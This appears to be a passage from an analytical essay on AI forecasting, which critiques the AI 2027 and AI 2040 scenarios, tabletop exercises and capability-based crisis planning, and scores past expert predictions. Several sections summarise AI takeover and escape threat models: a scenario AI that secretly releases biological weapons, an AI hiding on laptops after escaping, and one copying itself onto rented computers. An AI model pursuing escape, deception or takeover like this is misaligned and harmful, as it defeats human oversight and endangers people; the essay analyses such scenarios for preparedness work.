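Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The first one they reached became the "race" ending, and they later added a "slowdown" branch, starting from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful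 outcome as well. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

Working forwards makes it harder for authors to steer towards a conclusion they already hold, because each period has to follow from the last. But choosing the most likely step each time can lead to an unlikely ending. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of ignoring an AI accident, a 30% chance of tightening the law and a 30% chance of seizing the company. If the last two both lead to a treaty, the chance of a treaty is 60%. An author who always chooses the most likely step will have the government ignore the accident, and will write a story without a treaty.

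Many readers also took the title as the team's estimate of when AI would match people at everything. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

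### Writing an AI that plans better than its authors

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they set themselves "an impossible task". They compare it to predicting how a third world war would go, but say superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases.

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives its AI plans that a person could think of. In the race ending, people trust the AI system more each week that it doesn't betray them. The system, called Consensus-1, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, in a passage titled "Takeover", it secretly infects people in major cities with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

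Writing the story didn't require knowing what a superhuman strategist would do. One workable plan would be enough to set a lower bound on what such a strategist could do, and showing that the chemical spray would fail would refute only that plan.

However, the authors also wrote the other side's moves. In chess, an opponent searches for a refutation, but in a story the defenders try only what the authors think of and choose to include. No inspector in AI 2027 finds the pathogens in time, which reflects the authors' judgment about how well inspectors would do. A convincing lower bound would need people trying hard to defeat the plan. AI 2027 also assumes how capable the AI becomes and when, so it can't be evidence for either.

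Using only human ideas understates the AI's options, but it may also overstate how well the chosen plan would work against opponents who had read the same story.

### What changed in AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group released a second long scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", whereas the team had said AI 2027 was not a recommendation. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group called for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly and in view of one another.

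Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains AI 2040's new rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices because the team decided it would, but every other country has to behave believably, even if that means obstructing the United States. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo adds that readers should take everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. AI 2040 is therefore a very long forecast, conditional on governments making a deal. The team puts the chance of a deal at least roughly like this one at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with the deal there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

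It is sometimes hard to tell what a scenario's writers recommend from what they predict. In the story, AI makes countries so rich that the American government pays every citizen a dividend and sends smaller payments to people abroad. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run, but the team made them unequal because that seemed more realistic.

The scenario also avoids depicting a superhuman strategist for most of the story. Governments pause AI progress in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and they keep the systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. This part of the story can therefore draw on people's experience of containing clever humans. Alexander says that these defences would not hold a true superintelligence.

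But strategic ability still matters to the plot. Alexander asks where American politicians would find the will to make so many good decisions, and answers that the scenario relies on AI forecasters and advisers that voters have learned to trust. He calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy". It makes a strong prediction about how good AI advice would affect politics, and the eight-week chatbot experiment gives little reason to expect such large effects.

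### Planning for several futures

A detailed forecast follows one path, or two in the case of AI 2027. Scenario planners instead start with several different futures, which they don't rank by likelihood, and ask how a decision would turn out in each. CFG, a European think tank, arranged a set of AI scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. In one of them, The Plateau, a shortage of data limits progress and smaller, cheaper models spread.

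Suppose a ministry can either train its own staff to test AI systems or sign a ten-year contract with the leading AI company. If progress stalls, trained staff are still useful, but a ministry that signed the contract is overpaying for a product that many firms can match. If progress is fast and one company pulls ahead, the contract gives the ministry access to the best system, but without trained staff it cannot check what the system is doing. Training staff is the safer choice unless the ministry is very confident about which future will happen.

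Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for only one scenario. Influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people could spread before they had symptoms.

Scenario planners cannot entirely avoid judging how likely different futures are. They leave out alien invasions because they think them too unlikely, and their choice of futures determines which policies look safe. Preparing for every future may also cost too much, and a measure that helps in one may do harm in another. When that happens, somebody has to decide which future matters more.

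*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, recommends that governments use forecasts of advanced AI much as planners use scenarios. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review covers four main forecasting methods: expert surveys, forecasting sites and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of trends. It also treats technology companies' enormous investments as an indirect forecast, though companies may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind.

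The review finds serious gaps in these methods. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI, because it has not arrived. Developers' systems quickly reach the top scores on tests meant to measure progress. Few independent teams have tried to reproduce the most influential models or find errors in them. Officials have also made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event which of their decisions would change it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want more conditional forecasts and more collaboration between forecasters and scenario planners.

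Most of these methods estimate when a capability will exist. Fewer address what happens afterwards, which is a further gap for anyone interested in superhuman strategists. Sarma and colleagues suggest that stories and simulations may be especially useful for thinking about breaks with past trends, but their review concentrates on numerical methods.

They also recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reconsider, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks without help. The review projects that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration continues. Faisal's 2026 news report says the best models can already handle projects of about a working week, so governments that adopt this trigger may soon have to reconsider their plans.

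### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

It is often easier to say what a government would need in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) turns such questions into a four-step procedure.

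First, planners collect scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three features that each have two possible values, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. This is meant to prevent a lopsided collection like the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

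Second, planners list what a government might need to do by pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" and "deployment" together mean cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 such capabilities.

Third, they rate each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario call for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They then score, from 1 to 3, how effective it would be and how much it would harm others. The scale is coarse because a few raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on fine distinctions.

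Fourth, they choose a rule that reflects what the government wants. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule.

| Rule | What a capability needs in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | The scenario calls for it, effectiveness is at least 2 and harm is at most 2 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and harm is at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and harm is 1 |
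| No substitute | The response fails without it and effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", in scenarios that threaten human existence |

For example, cutting off an AI system that hospitals depend on might score 3 for effectiveness and 3 for harm. It would fail the no-regret rule, but it would meet the no-substitute rule if nothing else could stop the crisis. Keeping the ratings separate lets a government change its rule without rating everything again.

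In the team's trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in about one in 28 scenarios, compared with about nine in 28 for containing a deployed system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of them might fail.

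Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities because they ran out of working hours. Pairing every capability with each of the 28 scenarios gives 1,820 pairs, and at five ratings per pair, one person would have to make 9,100 judgments. Nobody rated any capability more than twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves, so they treat the results as a demonstration of the method. They also tried having language models do some of the rating, but say that someone would first have to check the models against experts.

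The method is also limited when the crisis involves a skilled opponent because, unlike a flood, an opponent looks for weak points. A government that is ready for 27 of 28 scenarios would score 96%, but a capable AI system would try to bring about the 28th. The no-substitute rule works better against such an opponent than the no-regret rule because it identifies gaps that would ruin the whole response. Even so, the opponent could choose a crisis that isn't in the collection.

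### Roles, turns and rules

In a tabletop exercise, nobody controls every side. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise from the point of view of the person who played a rogue AI. The dozen people at the table included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety.

The standard game starts a few months before AI systems can do all of an AI company's research. On each turn, players do what they think their character would realistically do, and a game master decides the results. Six or seven turns cover about a year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group had run about 100 exercises, most of this kind.

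Role-play exercises usually go much as AI 2027 does. The United States and China race each other, as do American companies, and the president struggles with the companies for control. The public is angry but achieves little. By the end, people have put superintelligent AI systems in charge of so much that the systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

In about four games, an AI system instead escaped and frightened governments into shutting down most data centres, while one or more of them secretly continued with a small number of chips. The escaped system moved between collections of laptops and looked for people who would protect it. It was the cleverest mind in the world, but had hardly any computing power. The players faced a question close to the one in the chess odds games, how far skill makes up for missing resources, but they ran out of time in every game before they could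 settle it.

About ten exercises began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like the one in AI 2040. These went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power so severely that safety research also made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Because these exercises assumed that both countries wanted a deal, they are little help in working out how to get the countries to want one.

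CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page describes an older game with more formal rules. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI. In one version, players lead governments or companies and spend their "talent" on research, which unlocks new technologies and products. They also take two other actions per turn, such as spending money or political influence, and the game master decides what happens.

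Facilitators of Intelligence Rising reviewed 43 games they ran over four years, almost 200 hours of play. They found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between countries or firms that had strong reasons to compete. Few players had both the resources to affect events and a good understanding of the risks, but those who did could make the outcome much safer or much more dangerous.

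These findings depend on the rules as well as the players. If the designers reward whoever unlocks a technology first, players will race for it. Forty-three games with the same designers are much weaker evidence than 43 separate histories would be. The AI 2027 exercises add little support for the scenario when they agree with it, because some were used in writing it and many later ones started from its plot.

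Role-play exercises provide better evidence than written scenarios about how people react, because real people take part. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames from 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. This is a useful warning for governments, although officials may behave differently when a mistake could kill people.

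### Who plays the superhuman strategist?

The largest weakness of these exercises is that a person has to play the AI, and no person can play like a superhuman strategist.

The game master can make up for this by declaring that the AI's plans succeed. If the player says, "I persuade the general to help me," the game master can rule that a superhuman persuader would manage it. But the exercise then shows only what the game master already believed about persuasion. One participant, in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies and felt that the speed of the game master's rulings limited the game.

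The person playing the AI may also have to decide what it wants. In the AI Futures Project's games, according to Kokotajlo, things sometimes turn out well because that player decides the AI is on humanity's side after all. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. Such a scene can show how executives might respond to a warning, but the number of games that end in takeover depends partly on the players' guesses about AI motives.

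Organisers could let an AI system play the part instead. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO exercise about the Arctic with an AI adversary. The exercise tested whether the AI could pursue consistent aims over several turns and behave in ways that experts would recognise as realistic. That is a sensible test of how well an AI imitates a known rival, but a better strategist could fail it. Many of Leela's best moves in odds games look like mistakes to chess experts, and experts on the Arctic might likewise reject an excellent move as unrealistic.

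Organisers could also weaken the human players. Ten people could play the AI together, with an hour for each turn, against rivals who each play alone and have five minutes. The AI team could also see some of its rivals' secret orders, to stand in for better prediction. The team would still be limited to ideas that humans can have, but its opponents would miss more of them. If the team did much better as its advantages grew, that would be some evidence of high returns to skill in the game.

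### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 115 professional forecasters questions about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

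Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and named the error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives people a reason for the break in relations, so the longer story is easier to believe even though more has to happen for it to come true. AI 2027 gives a reason for almost every event, in prose that a popular blogger made enjoyable to read. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

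That low figure doesn't apply to the story's outcome, which could also come about in many other ways. Someone may be almost certain that AI won't take over by the route in AI 2027 and still think takeover likely.

The same paper suggests a way to reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 people fitted a description, instead of what percentage did, the share of participants who committed the fallacy fell from 65% to 25%. Readers of a scenario could imagine 100 ways events could unfold from its first page, then estimate how many end in an AI takeover and how many of those involve biological weapons.

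Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. But the effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who imagined an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system thought they were less likely to.

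A vivid story about a superhuman strategist may lead readers to overrate dangers they can easily picture, such as drones and plagues. They may underrate an AI system that gains power through thousands of dull contracts, or by a method nobody can describe. Scenario writers may be affected too, since they spend months imagining the story.

### Finding the assumptions

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out the whole picture in a detailed scenario makes them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions also let people check later who was right. The team invited rival scenarios and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. Rival scenarios also help with the psychological problem, because someone who has pictured several futures in detail is less likely to treat one as inevitable.

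AI 2040 shows how putting dates on a plan can expose a weakness that a general call for international cooperation would not reveal. In the scenario, the agreement between the United States and China begins in 2029. In the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo put the median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. On that estimate, there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before the deal meant to control it begins. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough could come while the two countries were still negotiating.

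Readers of a scenario can find assumptions that its writers missed or played down. In the discussion under the AI 2040 announcement, one critic argued that controls on giant data centres would fail if researchers published a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader thought this unlikely, because about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on large amounts of computing power, but agreed that the possibility could decide whether the plan succeeds. Researchers can investigate the question by testing how much of the benefit of new training methods remains on small machines.

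## What expert forecasts got right and wrong

Enough AI forecasts have now passed their target dates to compare predictions of ability with predictions of consequences. Most forecasters expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did, but their predictions overestimated some consequences and underestimated others.

### Eighteen months of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

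Todd, who writes about AI, expected faster progress than most people did but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI systems would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's measure of task length. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed to be on track.

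He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose linearly, the usual mistake with exponential growth. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, so a test on which AI systems score near zero can be close to solved.

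The choice of questions affects the ranking. Todd mostly scored questions he had already answered, in a March 2025 article and in five formal forecasts, and nearly all were about how high a rising number would go. He also scored them before some of the deadlines. When a number is rising, a check in October can show that a forecast for December was too low but not that it was too high, so underestimates show up first. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies might still prove too high. Early scoring can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score was almost three times his forecast three months before the deadline.

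Todd is also generous to company leaders. He writes that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have done well. But 18 months is three times as long as predicted. Leaders also have a financial reason to predict fast progress, so they will look like good forecasters whenever progress is fast, and a slow period would be a better test of their judgment.

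The largest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI's AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard test questions and having new ideas. High test scores in mathematics soon led to comparable results outside the tests, unlike in political persuasion, where success also depends on getting people's attention.

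Most of the same forecasters, like Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. If Todd had raised his forecast of these effects in line with the test scores, it would have been less accurate.

### The 2022 tournament and the current panel

Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these questions covered AI systems' scores on three tests and their first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts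 gave them 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

Better language models produced all four results, so the forecasting errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were unrelated would make the full set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which overstates the difference between the two groups.

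Experts may also have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI because they were optimistic about their own subject. Experts on climate technology were more optimistic than superforecasters too, but their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

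Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But they found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. How well someone predicted AI test scores therefore doesn't show whether they are right about the danger.

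The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and other experts, and the institute compares their answers with the public's. Superforecasters also take part, and Todd made his five formal forecasts as a member. The panel has repeated the tournament's mistake. Its superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

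The panel also forecasts AI's consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in the early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how large they would be. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey that covered the effects of AI-assisted research on technology companies' value and hiring. In 2026 the institute repeated its question about 2040 for the first time, as its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. Asking the same people again can show whether those who underestimated AI's abilities also change their minds about its effects.

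Nobody can score the answers about 2040 for a long time, and "impact on society" is much harder to measure than a test score. One way around this is to ask people to predict what a later group of judges will conclude. Readers can easily confuse that prediction with the probability of the event itself. The institute had to correct its first report after an error about a question of this type.

### Ability and effects in one survey

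The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked the same people both kinds of question in a survey. The 421 respondents forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
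| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of the test forecasts were close. The respondents came largely through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. Groups of forecasters can evidently differ a great deal, so the errors were those of particular experts rather than of experts in general.

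On AI's consequences, the respondents expected about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual public concern. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Some who expected a surge in public concern thought AI would disrupt the job market or cause more alarm about safety.

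Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less data to extrapolate. That explanation seems right for public concern, but revenue had a clear trend and forecasters still missed it badly.

### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay forecasts five years of technology and politics. Nardo reviewed it in December 2026 in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) and concluded that the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. The table combines that review with Kokotajlo's own assessment in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) and dates from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

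| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents | Right, in roughly the right years |
| Enough revenue by 2023 to repay training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| AI assistants become common in 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | Too low |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
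| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong |
| A surge of AI propaganda | Much smaller than predicted |
| AI censorship and personal feeds divide people into separate internets | Did not happen as predicted |

An independent check weakly supports Nardo. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as we would expect when a forecast looks further ahead. The evaluator thought the technical claims were generally more accurate than the social ones, but based this on skimming the predictions rather than counting each group separately. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It also left out the essay's predictions for 2025 and 2026, including that the internet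 would finish splitting.

Nardo draws on Kokotajlo's interview, so the two assessments aren't independent either. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we read this essay closely because so much of it came true. Some of its accuracy may therefore be luck.

Kokotajlo is less certain about propaganda than Nardo's summary suggests. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong about its overall effect, but that the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he predicted, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Few persuasion effects were visible in the 2026 elections, so a very large effect is unlikely. The prediction of separate internets failed more clearly, since anyone can see that people with opposed politics still argue on the same sites.

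Kokotajlo attributes that failure to assuming that technology companies would keep leaning left and moderating discussion accordingly, as many seemed to do in 2021. He also expected AI to make this moderation more effective and conservatives to respond by building their own systems. He had extrapolated a political trend in the same way as a technical one, but it reversed. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or moved towards Donald Trump.

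### How AI 2027 is doing

The AI 2027 team compares the pace of real events with its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so ten months of the scenario would take about 15 months in reality. A July update raised the estimate to about 75%, and the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at 70 to 90%.

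The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around these averages. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue that year would be $18 billion, slightly less than the actual figure of about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, but according to Todd, the actual rate was about $65 billion. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that AI systems reached the scenario's August 2025 level on a test of computer use about a month late.

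The average also depends on how the team weighs its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned computing power. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the average pace from roughly 60% to 75%. They preferred to average by category, even though that makes reality look further behind their scenario.

The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' projects and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The team considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it chose as a measure shows no increase. It also suspects that the survey is a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. That may be true, but the team chose the survey before it knew the result.

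Another well-known forecast may have made a similar mistake about China. In a 2024 essay, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027 and an inevitable arms race between the United States and China. One reader of *How did Leo do* (2026), a review of the essay, thought Aschenbrenner's predictions had done well, except perhaps the one about the race. This is only one reader's opinion, and the review relied on an AI system for its analysis.

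### Software security, where both can be counted

Measuring both an AI ability and its harm in the same field is usually hard. In software security, though, researchers can test how well a model finds and exploits flaws, and others count the flaws that attackers use.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The warning about the model's hacking ability was therefore at least partly right.

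The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If 1.4% of flaws were exploited in both years, the number exploited more than doubled, from fewer than 700 out of a total below 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. This doesn't show whether the harm also doubled, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one small company or ten thousand hospitals. Most of the flaws also existed before anyone recorded them, so a rising count can mean that defenders are finding old weaknesses and software is becoming safer.

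On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. Many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

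People had feared an immediate wave of attacks. None had been reported after five days, though some break-ins take months to discover.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The warnings about PHP may have helped to prevent the predicted attacks. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The decoys show that attackers did try to use the flaws, so the danger was real, but they may also have been slower or less interested than people feared.

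Investigators could tell these explanations apart by comparing similar websites that installed the fixes at different times. If attackers broke into many of the sites that installed them late and few of those that installed them early, the defence mattered. If attackers left even the late sites alone for weeks, the warnings overstated the threat.

A small calculation shows why such forecasts are hard to score. Suppose a mass attack has a 60% chance of happening if nobody gives a warning. Suppose also that every ten percentage points in a published forecast lead people to take precautions that reduce the chance by five. If the forecast is f, the chance of an attack becomes

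0.6 − 0.5f

A forecaster who publishes 60% reduces the chance to 30% and will probably look alarmist. The only forecast that stays correct after people respond to it is 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But publishing 40% would leave people in more danger than publishing 60%, so the most accurate forecast is not the most useful one. Publishing two conditional forecasts, one for what happens if people do nothing and one for what happens if they take specified precautions, avoids this conflict.

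When a predicted harm doesn't happen, any forecaster can say that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs evidence that people acted differently because of the warning. There is some evidence of this in the PHP case but much less in the case of AI propaganda, since Kokotajlo explains his error mainly by changes in the politics of technology companies and doesn't credit anyone's defences.

Even when a warning leads people to look for flaws, they may not fix the ones they find. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. According to the review, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. If there are few attacks on the unfixed flaws, fixes can't be the reason.

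Forecasts of AI progress can affect that progress. Investors who expect a breakthrough may pay for the computers that make it possible, and governments that fear one may slow it down. The AI 2027 team now forecasts when AI systems would reach various levels if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown wouldn't make the forecast wrong. But it would prevent anyone from checking the dates directly.

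### Why skill with trend lines may not carry over

Nardo argues that the best AI forecasters had an advantage because they took graphs of exponential growth seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. But forecasters can't answer the questions that matter next from graphs of past progress. These include whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, how the public will react to an accident, and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

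AI test scores improve in many small steps, so a forecaster can compare several years of results and correct a bad estimate within months. But governments have never negotiated over superhuman AI, and the nearest precedents, such as nuclear arms treaties, differ enough that people can keep arguing about whether they apply. Politicians and rivals also respond to forecasts and to one another. A prediction that a government will merge its AI companies may give those companies a reason to lobby against the merger.

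Nardo also notes that AI 2027 is less precise than the 2021 essay, even though a larger team worked on it for months and looked ahead only two years, not five. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. Another reason may be that AI 2027 describes more radical technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that the scenario involves more technological transitions than the earlier essay, which would make it harder to predict even if politics didn't change.

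The division between technology and society is also a little too simple. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was good on revenue, which is a consequence of the technology, but wrong on building chip factories, which is a technical project. The number of people whose decisions determine the outcome may matter more. Revenue and chatbot use grew through millions of separate choices, so no one person could easily reverse them. The separate internets depended heavily on a few company owners, and the merger of China's AI companies depended on one government. Forecasters who are good at the first sort of question may have no special skill at the second, though a handful of cases can't establish this.

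A superhuman strategist would make that problem worse, because part of its skill would be influencing the few people who can reverse a trend. The lesson of Todd's scoring, to expect more than seems reasonable, would have improved forecasts about FrontierMath but worsened forecasts about AI propaganda, public alarm and the merger of China's AI companies.

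## Breaking the question into parts that can be estimated

Even without a trend to extend, forecasters can break the question of what a superhuman strategist would do into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. The method has five steps.

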